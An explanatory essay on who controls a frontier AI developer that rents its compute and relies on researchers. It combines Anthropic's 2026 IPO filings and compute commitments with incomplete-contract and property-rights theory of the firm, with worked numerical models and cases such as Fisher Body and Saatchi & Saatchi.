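# Who controls a frontier AI developer whose main assets are people and rented compute

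## What a frontier AI developer owns, rents and employs

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable of their time. The best-known American ones are Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI. Training such a model takes specialised researchers and a very large amount of compute, meaning chips, data centres and electric power. Training produces the model's weights, a long list of numbers. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough compute can run the model.

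Four groups have some say over a frontier AI developer that rents its compute: its directors, its shareholders, its staff and its compute suppliers. They usually want compatible things. But suppose the board wants to hold back a model it thinks unsafe, the shareholders want the revenue, many of the researchers threaten to leave, and the data centre owner's contract is coming up for renewal. Which group gets its way?

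Company law gives control of a firm to its board. Economists who study incomplete contracts (contracts that leave some situations open, as nearly all long ones do) look instead for whoever controls the assets that the other parties cannot do without. The two answers are usually the same in a firm that owns its factory. They can differ in a firm that depends on people who may resign and machines that belong to someone else, so it helps to start by listing what the firm owns, rents and employs.

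Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the best-documented case because it had to publish its accounts and describe its main contracts before listing its shares on Nasdaq in November 2026.

### Directors, shareholders and the charter

A company is a legal person that can own property, sign contracts and sue in its own name, so the corporation itself owns Claude's weights, not its shareholders or directors. Shareholders own shares, which normally carry a claim on profits and a vote. They use their votes mainly to elect directors and to approve a few large steps such as a merger. Directors set the company's policy and appoint or dismiss the chief executive. The charter, the company's founding document, fixes its purpose, its classes of shares and which class elects which directors. Shareholders, directors and the chief executive must all follow the charter, although holders of enough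 votes can usually amend it.

The board can direct what the corporation does, including ordering it to stop training a model, but it cannot order an engineer to stay or a supplier to renew a contract.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh more than shareholders' returns. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company files before it sells shares to the public, lists three things the directors must balance: the financial interests of stockholders, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the company's stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The duty does not rank the three, so it, on the whole, expands the directors' discretion much more than it constrains them. A board that delayed a profitable model on safety grounds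 could defend itself more easily than an ordinary company's board could, but a board that released the model could also claim to have struck a balance.

At Anthropic, a body of financially disinterested trustees, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects a majority of the directors, while a single share held by the founders' company carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*, explained that Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules because one holder can elect most of the board, so it may skip some requirements for independent directors. However, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the same document as allowing founders and employees to overrule the trust if they act together.

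### The inputs, one by one

Ownership normally combines legal title, use and security against loss. Someone who owns a house without a mortgage has title to it, lives in it, and need not fear that anyone will take it away. A developer that rents most of its compute can use that compute, but does not have title to it and could lose access.

| Input | Who holds legal title | Who has physical possession | Who could withdraw it |
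|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Nobody; the company has employment contracts | The researchers, who carry their own know-how | Each researcher, by resigning |
| Compute | Cloud providers, chip lessors, landlords | Whoever runs the data centre | Suppliers, at the end of a contract or after a default |
| Weights and code | The developer | The developer, with working copies on suppliers' machines | Nobody lawfully, but suppliers can switch off the machines |
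| Data | The developer for some; authors, licensors and customers for the rest | The developer, largely on rented storage | Licensors, customers and courts |
| Customers | Nobody | Nobody | Each customer, by leaving |
| Cash | The developer | Banks and custodians | Creditors, as bills fall due |

*Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $3.15 billion on personnel and $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Control depends on what the company would lose without its people, which payroll spending does not measure. An employment contract normally gives the company the code an engineer writes, but the engineer's memory of which experiments failed and why leaves with the engineer.

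Cloud providers own the data centres and the graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI work) on which Anthropic's models run (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Anthropic has begun a second arrangement, called Anthropic Direct, which mostly does not involve ownership either. Outside partners secure the land, power and buildings and then manage the sites, while Anthropic leases the computing equipment (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

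A separate financing company may also own the chips. In June 2026 Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* described a debt deal of roughly $36 billion, then unconfirmed, that the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were arranging. A company set up only to hold the chips would buy Google's AI chips, known as TPUs, and lease them to Anthropic. That company would own the chips, the data centre operator would house them, and Anthropic could use them for as long as it paid.

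Anthropic owns its models' weights and code. Owning the weights protects the company against losing a model, but is much weaker protection against having nowhere to run it. A model runs only where there is a copy of its weights, and Anthropic spreads its work over chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD in several providers' data centres. A supplier that cut off service would not acquire the model, and Anthropic could load another copy elsewhere if it found the capacity.

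Data has the most mixed ownership. A developer may own the examples its staff write, but other people hold the copyright to much of the training text. Business customers generally keep their rights to what they send to a model.

Customers are the least secure input. About 80% of Anthropic's first-half revenue came from usage-based fees, and Kahn noted that many contracts let customers cut their use or leave with little or no notice. In June, the company had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to deliver.

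Cash is simpler because directors can spend it as they see fit, within the law and subject to what the company has already promised to pay. Mowshowitz put Anthropic's cash holdings at $131 billion in October. The stock market listing then raised about $91.6 billion from the public, before costs, and $26.0 billion from a group of chip and cloud companies that included Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom, as Anthropic (2026) announced when the sale closed. Those companies received shares without ordinary voting rights.

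### How much Anthropic has promised to pay

In the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent about $482 million on property and equipment, and by 30 June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, from the trade newsletter Global Data Center Hub (2026), compares the two figures. This overstates the contrast a little, because it sets six months of spending against many years of rent. A fairer comparison uses the change in leases over the same six months. Leases not yet begun stood at about $50.2 billion at the end of 2025, so they grew by about $271 billion.

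Besides its leases, Anthropic has agreed to buy cloud services, often in fixed minimum amounts. Its purchase and lease obligations total $900.9 billion, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), which took the figure from Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 10 November. Lower totals circulated in October, partly because Anthropic left the total blank in the first version of the filing and reporters added up different parts of it.

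The payments stretch over almost two decades. About $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026, and about half of the total is due before the end of 2030. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives Anthropic's third-quarter revenue as $17.0 billion. Four quarters at that level would bring in slightly less than the first year's payments, although revenue has been rising steeply, from $11.6 billion the quarter before.

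Not all of these commitments are firm. An amendment of 2 November had put the total at $895.4 billion, and Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reported that $213.8 billion of it, a little under a quarter, depended on contractual conditions or came with rights to terminate. A right to terminate can help whichever side holds it.

In return, Anthropic gets the use of the buildings and machines. Franzen reported that the contracts do not guarantee delivery on Anthropic's preferred schedule, and that a failure to meet certain obligations could trigger defaults under other agreements and put access to essential resources at risk. Landlords and chip lessors also depend on Anthropic, because they raise money for their buildings and machines on the strength of its promise to pay. A supplier that drove Anthropic into default would therefore damage its own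 finances.

### Developers that own their compute

Google, by contrast, designs its own AI chips, runs its own data centres and sells computing capacity to customers including Anthropic, which had committed about $121.3 billion to Google's cloud alone by early November. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reported in June that Google planned to raise $80 billion to expand its AI infrastructure. SpaceX owns large numbers of Nvidia chips, which it uses for xAI and also rents out. Between May and October 2026, it agreed to supply Anthropic with up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029. Meta builds data centres mainly for its own products, though it leases some capacity as well. OpenAI is more like Anthropic, since it has obtained most of its compute from other companies, including Microsoft and Oracle.

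A supplier has more leverage over a company that rents compute than over one that owns it, because rented compute can be taken back. SpaceX depends on Nvidia for chips, just as Anthropic depends on SpaceX for compute. But Nvidia cannot recall chips it has sold, so its leverage is limited to the next order. A company that rents out compute can refuse to renew, and sometimes it can end the rental early. The investment research firm PitchBook (2026) noted that either side could end the SpaceX arrangement on 90 days' notice, and that xAI competes directly with Anthropic.

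Amazon, Google and Microsoft also supply Anthropic with compute while competing with it. Anthropic warned investors that these suppliers might put their own computing needs first and might learn about its business from how it uses their machines. So far Google and SpaceX have evidently valued the rent more than the chance to deny a rival compute, but either could change its mind if compute became scarcer or the rivalry intensified.

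Even when a developer owns its compute, its AI researchers are not in charge. Google's researchers do not own its data centres, just as Anthropic's do not own Amazon's. Ownership does affect who can refuse them compute. At Google, that is the management of the same corporation, which answers to one board and can settle a dispute between the cloud business and the AI laboratory by instruction. Anthropic has to bargain with another company that has its own shareholders.

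### What would count as control

A dispute can show who would win a bargain of that sort or a quarrel inside the company, which a list of titles cannot. Someone controls a decision if the company does what that person wants even though others with some claim to decide want something else, and the decision still stands after those others have used whatever powers they have.

By that test, the filing already contains one small piece of evidence. Anthropic has at times sought more computing resources than cloud providers were willing to supply and did not get them, so the suppliers prevailed on the quantity of compute. This does not show that they could decide which models Anthropic releases, because a party may control one matter without controlling another. The third quarter's accounts are weaker evidence. Anthropic attributed its operating loss partly to $5.0 billion of compute under short-term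 commitments, which cost significantly more than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts. But buyers who need a scarce good at short notice pay more for it even when no supplier threatens them.

If nobody has ever defied a board, outsiders cannot tell whether it is powerful or has learned to ask only for what the staff and suppliers will accept. The most informative cases are therefore the rare ones in which directors used their full legal powers against people the company depended on, and the outcome is public.

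## How ownership gives control when contracts are incomplete

A court can settle a dispute between a developer and its supplier if their contract covers the issue. The economic theory of ownership deals with disputes where the contract doesn't address the issue or a court couldn't establish the facts. It predicts that the owner of the asset decides in these cases, and that anyone who wants a different decision has to pay for it. Economists developed the theory for coal mines and printing presses, long before AI developers rented chips to train models.

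### Why contracts have gaps

Oliver Hart's Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2017), describes a power plant that stands next to a coal mine and burns its coal. The two firms sign a long-term contract that sets the price, quantity and quality of the coal. The plant needs pure coal, but coal can contain many impurities, and nobody knows at the start which one will matter. Ten years later, the impurity that matters turns out to be ash. High-ash coal is cheaper to mine but more expensive to burn, and the contract does not forbid it.

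The firms could have tried to list every impurity and what to do about each, but the list would take a great deal of work to write and would probably still miss something. Even a clause that covers the event is of little use if a court cannot check the facts. Economists call a fact observable if the parties can see it, and verifiable if they can also prove it to an outsider. For example, both managers may know that the mine has neglected its equipment but be unable to prove it.

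Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978) pointed out in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* that a firm can gain by threatening to break even a clear contract, because the delay during a lawsuit hurts the other side. As their example of how much enforcement can cost, they cited the litigation over Westinghouse's uranium supply contracts, which the company had cancelled nearly three years earlier.

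Gaps in a contract do little harm if each side can easily go elsewhere. They matter after a relationship-specific investment, which is money or effort worth much more within one relationship than outside it. Klein and colleagues imagined a publisher who rents a printing press for $5,500 a day. The owner just breaks even, with running costs of $1,500 a day and fixed costs of $4,000 a day. Once the press is in place, the best offer from any other publisher is $3,500. The first publisher can now claim that business is bad and cut the rent to slightly above $3,500, and the owner does better by accepting than by changing customers. This tactic, called hold-up, puts $2,000 a day of the owner's rent at risk. If there were no second publisher, the owner would accept anything above $2,500, which covers the running costs plus the $1,000 a day the press could earn if moved.

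The press owner can hold up the publisher too. A newspaper cannot wait a week for another press, so the owner might invent a breakdown and ask for more than $5,500. Klein and colleagues suggested that this dependence may be why newspapers generally own their presses, while book publishers, who can wait and can use a press anywhere in the country, generally do not.

Firms usually expect hold-up, and much of the waste comes from their efforts to avoid it. A publisher may pay for standby presses it wouldn't otherwise need, and Hart's power plant may be built midway between several mines, which raises its transport costs. Anthropic's use of chips from four makers may partly be a similar precaution, although it also needs more chips than any one maker will supply.

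The prospect of future business also restrains both sides. A supplier that exploits a customer today may lose that customer's later orders, and Klein and colleagues thought this threat prevented much of the exploitation that written contracts could not. The threat works as long as the later orders are worth more to the supplier than the gain from exploiting the customer.

### What an owner gets

Oliver Williamson, who did much of the early work on hold-up, stressed the effort wasted on haggling. A buyer may have many possible suppliers before signing a contract but only one afterwards, and the two can then spend a great deal of effort fighting over the gains. Williamson's remedy was to bring such dealings inside one firm.

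In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, Grossman and Hart (1986) found this explanation incomplete. It didn't show why a selfish supplier would become less selfish after selling the business and staying on as an employee. And if buying a supplier always reduced the trouble, a firm could buy all its suppliers, pay the former owners as before and never be worse off, so nothing would limit the size of firms.

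A contract can give someone specific rights over an asset, such as the right to 10,000 copies from a printing press. If the book sells well and the publisher wants another print run that the contract does not mention, the owner of the press decides whether to print it. Grossman and Hart defined owning an asset as holding its residual rights of control, which are the rights to decide anything about the asset that the contract has not given to someone else.

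A purchase moves the residual rights from the seller to the buyer, which has a drawback as well as a benefit. If the power plant buys the mine, it can order low-ash coal and replace a mine manager who refuses. But a manager with an idea for running the mine better now needs the plant's permission, and the plant can demand a share of the gains, so she has less reason to look for ideas. The plant cannot reliably promise to interfere only when that would be useful, because residual rights cover the matters that nobody could list in advance.

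The buyer also gains little if the mine manager is irreplaceable, since she could ask for an enormous raise before switching to low-ash coal.

*Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) narrows ownership to the power to keep other people from using an asset. This power also gives the owner some control over people. Someone who owns a firm's assets can dismiss one worker and keep the rest, while a customer who dislikes that worker can only stop dealing with the whole firm. Workers who need an asset therefore have a reason to please whoever controls access to it. A researcher whose experiments need ten thousand chips has this reason to please the company that controls access to them, at least until another company offers as many.

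Residual rights also let an owner save money on things the contract does not specify. Hart, with Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, studied private prisons in America. Their contracts with the government cover food, hygiene and health care in more detail than the use of force and the quality of the guards. A private operator can therefore hire cheap, unqualified guards, which the government could forbid if it owned the prison. Hart cited some evidence that private prisons are more violent. Safety testing at an AI developer is similarly difficult to specify, and whoever holds the residual rights decides how much of the unspecified part gets done.

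### The model with numbers

Suppose an AI lab runs its software on one supplier's chips. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

At the start, the two parties agree on who owns the chips. They cannot write a useful contract about how they will use the chips later or how hard the lab should work to adapt its software, because nobody could describe or prove these things well enough.

The lab then spends i on adapting its software, which creates a value of 20√i if the two keep working together. Because of the square root, each extra million adds less than the one before.

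Then something happens that the contract did not cover, such as the lab's new model needing the machines arranged differently. Both sides can now see what to do and could easily write a contract for it, so they bargain. The lab has already spent its money and cannot get it back by walking away.

The bargain gives each side its outside option, which is what it would get without a deal, plus half of whatever the two gain by agreeing. Suppose the supplier's outside option is zero and the lab could keep a fraction λ of the value after a split. The lab then receives

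λ × 20√i + ½ × (1 − λ) × 20√i = 10(1 + λ)√i.

After subtracting its spending, i, the lab is left with 10(1 + λ)√i − i. One more dollar of spending brings it 5(1 + λ)/√i dollars, so it stops spending when that equals one, at √i = 5(1 + λ). The efficient amount of spending maximizes 20√i − i. This amount is 100, which creates a value of 200 and leaves a net surplus of 100.

| Share of value that survives a split (λ) | Lab spends | Value created | Lab's gain after costs | Supplier's gain | Net surplus |
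|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 100 | 25 | 50 | 75 |
| 0.6 | 64 | 160 | 64 | 32 | 96 |
| 1 | 100 | 200 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

With λ at zero, the lab could still spend 100 and create a value of 200, but its half would only just cover its costs. It therefore spends 25 and keeps 25 after costs.

The two sides always reach a deal in this model, so the lab never uses its outside option. The option still determines how much the lab invests, because it determines how much of the value the lab can keep. *Vertical Integration and Firm Boundaries* (Lafontaine and Slade, 2007), a survey of research on which activities firms keep in-house, gives a general version of the formula. In it, an investor gives equal weight to what a dollar of investment would return with a deal and without one.

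Ownership of the chips determines λ. If the supplier owns them, it can shut the lab out, and software that runs only on those chips becomes worthless, so λ is zero. If the lab owns them, it can carry on alone and loses only the help of the supplier's engineers. If λ is then 0.6, buying the chips raises the lab's gain from 25 to 64 and lowers the supplier's from 50 to 32. Any price between 18 and 39 above the chips' ordinary price leaves both better off.

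If the software ran equally well on anyone's chips, λ would be one regardless of who owned the chips, and buying them would have no effect. Ownership affects investment only when it changes what a party would have left if the parties separated.

### Who should own which assets

The supplier may also invest, for instance by tuning its chips to the lab's models. Suppose that spending j creates a further value of 10√j, and that if the two part ways, whoever owns the chips keeps 60% of the value of its own investment while the other side keeps none of the value of its own. If the lab owns the chips, the lab's work yields a net surplus of 96 and the supplier's about 19, or 115 together. If the supplier owns them, the figures are 75 and 24, or 99 together, so the lab should own the chips.

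If the supplier's work is more valuable, at 30√j, the total is about 265 when the lab owns the chips and 291 when the supplier does, so the supplier should keep them. In general, ownership should go to the party whose investment matters most, as long as ownership makes a real difference to that party's incentive to invest. Grossman and Hart added that two firms should stay separate if each cares mainly about how its own assets are used.

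Nobody has to enforce this rule. If the wrong party owns an asset, the party that should own it can offer to buy it at a price that would leave both better off, unless the buyer cannot raise the money.

Hart and Moore extended the reasoning to several people and assets, using the example of a luxury yacht. A chef can spend 100 to learn a cuisine that is worth 240 to one rich customer and nothing to anybody else. The yacht's skipper is easy to replace. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef will later need the agreement of both the skipper and the customer, and will get a third of the 240. That share is 80, less than the cost of learning, so the chef won't learn. If the customer owns the yacht, the chef needs only the customer's agreement, gets half, or 120, and learns. So it can make sense for an indispensable person, here the customer, to own an asset even if they invest nothing.

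Hart and Moore then let other customers use the yacht and split it into a galley and a hull that are useless apart. If the chef owns the galley and the skipper owns the hull, each can block the other. If the chef owns both, the chef needs nobody's consent to profit from new skills. The skipper loses nothing, because the skipper already needed the chef's consent, and the customer bargains with one person instead of two. One party should therefore own assets that are useless apart. This applies to chips and the network equipment that joins them into a single machine, if neither is useful without the other. Unrelated assets should have separate owners.

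Hart and Moore also concluded that an outsider, someone who neither invests nor contributes anything the others need, should normally have no control, because an outsider with control takes a share of the gains and weakens everyone else's reason to invest. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, conflicts with this conclusion, but the trust is meant to protect people outside the bargain, and the model includes only the value that goes to the people in it. Anyone who thinks an AI developer could do the public serious harm may accept some lost investment in return for that protection.

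### Could a cleverer contract do the same job?

In the model, people can work out how much money will be at stake but cannot describe the coal or chips they will want. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole argued in 1999 that such people could do without ownership, because they could write a contract based on the possible gains and costs they foresee and describe the goods later.

Hart approached the argument through a simpler idea, assigning bargaining power by contract. The contract could let the lab make one final offer that the supplier may only accept or refuse. The lab would offer slightly more than the supplier's costs, keep nearly all of the value, and invest the efficient 100 without owning any chips. However, the supplier would have no reason to cut its costs, because the lab would lower its offer by the same amount. Owning the chips could give the supplier a reason, since it could sell their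 use to someone else.

Maskin and Tirole dealt with this by writing a game into the contract. Suppose both managers know the true cost of low-ash coal but cannot prove it to a court. The mine manager announces a cost, and earns more under the contract if she announces a higher one. The power plant's manager may challenge her by naming a lower figure. After a challenge, the mine manager pays a large fine to a third party, then chooses whether to supply coal at a price halfway between the two figures.

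Suppose the true cost is $60 a ton, but the mine manager announces $80. The plant challenges her by naming $60, which sets the price at the halfway point, $70. She makes $10 a ton by supplying at that price, so she supplies, which proves that she lied, and the plant collects the fine. If the true cost had been $80, she would have refused to sell at $70, and the plant would have paid a fine itself. The plant therefore challenges only lies, and the manager tells the truth because she expects this. The contract can now reward her for cutting costs, just as ownership would have.

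One possible reply is that the plant or the mine might make a secret deal with the third party. Hart was not convinced, because the contract could forbid such deals and it is unclear how anyone would enforce a secret one. In 1999 Ilya Segal, and separately Hart and Moore, showed that ownership matters again if the parties are indifferent to risk, cannot use third parties and can always renegotiate afterwards. Hart later wrote that he was not very comfortable with those assumptions.

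Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues (2012), in *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations*, found a more serious weakness: the kind of game Maskin and Tirole relied on stops producing the truth, even approximately, once there is the slightest doubt about what each side knows. If each manager's estimate of the cost may be a little off, a plant manager who believed the cost was $60 but hears $80 must consider whether the mine manager is better informed, since a mistaken challenge means a large fine. They also argue that outside options can help when information is uneven, and that owning an asset is one way to have one.

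The proof allows for many kinds of doubt, but *Robustness of subgame perfect implementation* (2016), a Bank of England working paper, objects that people usually know their own preferences better than anyone else does, and it considers only doubts that fit this pattern. The games also have trouble in practice. When Aghion, Fehr and colleagues had people play one in a laboratory for *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation* (2017), a substantial number lied even when everyone had perfect information.

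Eighteen years after Maskin and Tirole published their game, Hart knew of no real contract that used it. He attributed this to people being less rational than the theory had assumed, rather than to judges, since clever judges would have learned to enforce the game by then. He moved on to models that drop the rationality assumption.

This is a gap in the theory's foundations, but it mostly concerns why people sign incomplete contracts. Whatever their reason for signing one, the owner of the machines still decides what the contract doesn't cover.

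### What the model leaves out

Holmström (1999) objected in *The Firm as a Subeconomy* that the Hart-Moore model, taken literally, explains why individuals own assets but not why firms do. In the yacht story, owning the yacht gives the chef more reason to learn. But corporations own data centres, and even Google's researchers do not own the ones they use.

Grossman and Hart treated the shareholders as the owners and the board as their delegate. That is reasonable if everyone inside the firm wants roughly the same thing. It is less useful when the board and staff disagree, because the model does not specify who has the authority to act for the firm.

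The model also assumes that bargaining always ends in the best available deal, so the only loss comes from people investing too little beforehand. Hart regarded this assumption as a significant limitation, since real negotiations do break down. Even when they don't, a party without money may be unable to buy the decision it wants. In Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton's 1992 model, an investor with control closes down a project that the manager loves, and the manager cannot afford to pay the investor to keep it open.

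Owning more can also make people behave worse, because someone with a good outside option may spend time improving it instead of doing the job. Hart and Holmstrom (2002), in *Theory of firm scope*, noted that in several extensions of the model it is therefore sometimes best to take assets away from a person whose investment matters.

### General Motors and Fisher Body

The best-known and most disputed example of hold-up is the case of General Motors and Fisher Body. In 1919 General Motors agreed to buy nearly all its closed car bodies from Fisher for ten years, at cost plus a percentage, and it took a majority of Fisher's shares. Demand for closed cars then rose quickly, and in 1926 General Motors bought the rest of the company.

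Klein, Crawford and Alchian explained the purchase as a response to hold-up. They argued that Fisher had profited from the formula by using too much labour and by refusing to build its plants next to those of General Motors. Ronald Coase, whose 1937 article had started the economic study of why firms exist, went back to the records and in 2000 denied that any such hold-up had happened. In the same year, Robert Freeland argued that General Motors mainly wanted to keep the Fisher brothers, and that buying their company made General Motors more dependent on them. Klein defended the hold-up account for decades, beginning with *Vertical Integration as Organizational Ownership* (1988).

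The case is weak evidence for either side, because several motives could explain the purchase and historians disagree about basic facts, such as where Fisher put its plants. Lafontaine and Slade left all the literature on it out of their tables because it was mostly qualitative.

### What the evidence supports

Studies of many firms show that a firm is more likely to make something itself when it requires specialised investments. Lafontaine and Slade listed five studies of specialised tools and equipment, covering car parts, aerospace, chemicals, shipbuilding and engineering. All five found this pattern, and it was statistically significant in three. Six of seven studies of specialised skills and knowledge found it too. Naval shipbuilders also tended to do work themselves when a late component would have delayed the rest of the ship.

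Those results support Klein, Crawford and Alchian, and Williamson. They don't necessarily support the property-rights model of Grossman, Hart and Moore, which sometimes has different implications. In the example above, raising the value of the supplier's work from 10√j to 30√j puts more money at risk of hold-up. Williamson's reasoning would then imply that the two firms should merge, while the property-rights model implies that the supplier should keep the chips.

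Few studies have tested that difference directly. Daron Acemoglu and colleagues found that British manufacturers were less likely to own their suppliers in industries where the suppliers did a lot of research, and more likely to own them where the manufacturers did, as the property-rights model predicts. Franchise chains also fit the model, because they own fewer of their outlets when the local manager's effort matters more, but a simpler theory about rewarding effort predicts the same. Lafontaine and Slade judged that the evidence on ordinary dealings between manufacturers and suppliers did not much favour the property-rights model where the two theories disagree.

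Many of these studies have weaknesses. Researchers often relied on managers' ratings to measure how specialised an investment was. Firms also choose their suppliers, products and ownership together, which makes it hard to tell what caused what.

Trucking offers a cleaner test of the theory, and Hart counted the evidence as support. George Baker and Thomas Hubbard studied the spread in America of on-board computers, which let trucking firms check how drivers treated the trucks. As the computers spread, fewer drivers owned the trucks they drove. That makes sense if drivers had owned trucks because no contract could make them careful with someone else's.

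A later paper, *Vertical Integration and Input Flows*, raised a different doubt using American data on shipments from plants whose owners also had plants further down the production chain. In most of the samples, roughly half of these supplying plants shipped nothing to other plants in their own firm, though the share was about a quarter under looser definitions of an internal shipment. If firms bought suppliers mainly to secure physical inputs, we would expect them to use those inputs more. An owner may still benefit from having an internal supplier to fall back on, just as the lab benefits from an outside option it never uses. But firms may also combine for things other than physical inputs, such as good managers and their knowledge.

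## Why ownership controls less when the critical asset is people

A firm that buys an AI laboratory gains control of its code, brand and equipment, just as the buyer of a coal mine gains control of the mine. But much of the laboratory's value may lie in its researchers, who can resign right after the purchase. Economists call people's skills and knowledge human capital, and describe it as inalienable because it stays with the person whatever contract she signs.

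The theory of ownership already allowed for one irreplaceable person, a mine manager. If a whole research team is equally irreplaceable, a company that owns everything else may have much less control than its legal title suggests.

### Why nobody can sign away the right to quit

An employee or a founder can promise to stay, but the promise is hard to enforce. *A Theory of Debt Based on the Inalienability of Human Capital* (Hart and Moore 1991, final version 1994) models an entrepreneur who must borrow to start a profitable project. She can promise to repay the investor out of the project's earnings, but she can also walk away at any time. The investor may then take the project's equipment, but he cannot take her savings, make her work or have her jailed for quitting.

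Suppose the project earns 10 a year while the entrepreneur runs it, and the equipment is worth nothing to anyone else. She can credibly agree to work this year for 2 and pay the investor 8, because he can seize the whole 10 if she refuses to pay at the end of the year. She can't credibly promise the same for next year, because at the start of that year there are no earnings to seize yet, so she can quit and ask for better terms. The project earns nothing unless she works and the investor lets her use the equipment, so they split the 10 equally. Over the two years the investor gets 13 instead of the promised 16.

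The freedom to quit can hurt the entrepreneur too. Investors who expect her to renegotiate will lend less, and Hart and Moore showed that some profitable projects never get funded as a result. Bargaining may also fail after investors have lent the money. Suppose a project in default could still earn 20, the entrepreneur can credibly promise the investor only 10 of it, and the equipment would sell for 12. The investor sells the equipment, even though continuing the project would have earned 8 more.

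Lenders can wait longer for repayment if the borrower's equipment is durable and useful to others. If a developer stops repaying a loan for chips, the lender can seize them and lease them to another company, but a lender that financed a research team would have nothing to seize.

American and British courts do not order employees to keep working, although employers can make leaving expensive and a court may award damages against someone who breaks an employment contract. Such an order would help little in research anyway, because no judge could tell whether an unwilling researcher was doing her best.

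### Power that comes from access

The law does not hold staff in place, so shareholders' control over them must come from something else. *In Search of New Foundations* (Zingales, 2000) argues that the great industrial firms of the twentieth century had a hold over skilled workers because they owned scarce equipment and had few competitors, which left those workers with nowhere else to use their skills. By 2000, the paper argues, this hold had weakened because finance was easier to get, equipment was easier to replace and there were more rival employers.

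In *Power in a Theory of the Firm* (1998), Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales proposed that access to a critical resource is a source of power besides ownership. A resource is critical if the rest of the firm would produce much less without it. For example, an AI developer might let a researcher work on its largest training runs. The access gives her no property, and it gives her power only if she learns how those runs behave. The developer then comes to depend on her, and she can ask for more money or more say in its decisions.

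Owning the chips would be a worse incentive, because she could profit from selling them whether or not she had learned anything. Owning them might also discourage her from adapting them to the developer's work, since that could lower their value to anyone else. The 1998 paper therefore gives a reason for an outside party to own the assets, whereas in Hart and Moore's earlier model outsiders should normally have no control.

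A critical resource can also be a talented person, an idea or a strategy. *The Influence of the Financial Revolution on the Nature of Firms* (Rajan and Zingales, 2001) describes an organisation as such a resource and everyone who has come to depend on it. Its boundaries may differ from the legal company's. It may include a supplier that has built its business around the company and effectively exclude a division that could easily set up on its own.

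Companies can use this kind of dependence to keep people they do not own. As staff adapt to one another and to the company's tools, their working relationships become a critical resource that a rival cannot copy quickly. Fast-moving companies have some extra protection because a group that leaves may find its technology out of date by the time it has filled the gaps in its team. Anyone leaving a frontier AI developer faces a serious risk of this.

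People develop skills that only one employer values because they expect that employer to grow and reward them. Zingales pointed out that a temporary shortage of money can therefore permanently damage a company. Once staff doubt the rewards, they stop specialising, and the company may be worth less even after its funding recovers.

Film sequels show how people can claim part of an asset's value without owning it. A studio owns the right to make the sequel to a hit film, but it may need the same star. Sequels cost about 20% more than the originals, according to a figure Zingales cited. An animation studio has no star to pay, so it keeps the whole value. This fits the theory, although sequels may also cost more for other reasons, such as more elaborate effects.

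He also cited Amar Bhide's finding that 71% of the firms on the Inc 500, a list of fast-growing young American firms, had founders who copied or modified an idea from a previous job. The list includes only successful firms, so it provides little evidence of how often such departures succeed.

### The split at Saatchi & Saatchi

Rajan and Zingales's main example is the British advertising agency Saatchi & Saatchi. In 1994 its chairman, Maurice Saatchi, proposed a generous package of share options for himself. The shares had done badly for years, and the American fund managers who controlled 30% of them were furious. As Zingales tells it, the shareholders voted the package down and Saatchi left. Several senior executives soon resigned and joined the Saatchi brothers in starting a rival agency, M&C Saatchi, in 1995. It quickly won some of the old agency's most important clients. The original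 company, later renamed Cordiant, was badly damaged.

The investors stopped Saatchi from getting his options, but they could not control whether he and his colleagues stayed, which mattered more to the value of their shares. Rajan and Zingales explained the departures by saying that colleagues and clients had grown used to working with Saatchi and relied on him more than on the rest of the agency. His talent therefore gave him influence over his colleagues' talent and the client accounts.

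This is a single case, chosen because it fits the argument, so we can't infer from it how often staff leave with a departing boss. Leaving is also unusually easy in advertising, because a new agency needs little more than an office and some clients. Researchers who leave an AI developer need an enormous amount of compute to do the same work again.

The Saatchi investors won a vote but lost much of the firm. Robert Monks, an activist shareholder, had the opposite experience at the retailer Sears. After failing badly to win other shareholders' votes, he paid for a full-page newspaper advertisement that named the directors and called them non-performing assets. According to Zingales, they were so embarrassed that they made every change he had proposed.

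Rajan and Zingales thought that the Saatchi chairman's pay was reasonable given the power he already had, and that the directors should have acted much earlier to prevent the split. The directors could have made people depend on the agency as a whole by deciding who reported to whom and who dealt with which clients. An AI developer's board could similarly make sure that several people understand each important project.

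Rajan (2012), in *The Corporation in Finance*, described the same problem over a firm's lifetime. A new firm needs unusual people to make something distinctive, but outside investors gain control only after the firm has standardised its work enough that those people can be replaced. Henry Ford's factory, for instance, used parts so precise that the assembly line no longer needed artisans to rework them. Rajan expected standardisation to leave many mature firms less able to innovate. A developer that made its researchers easy to replace might therefore lose some of the inventiveness its investors had paid for.

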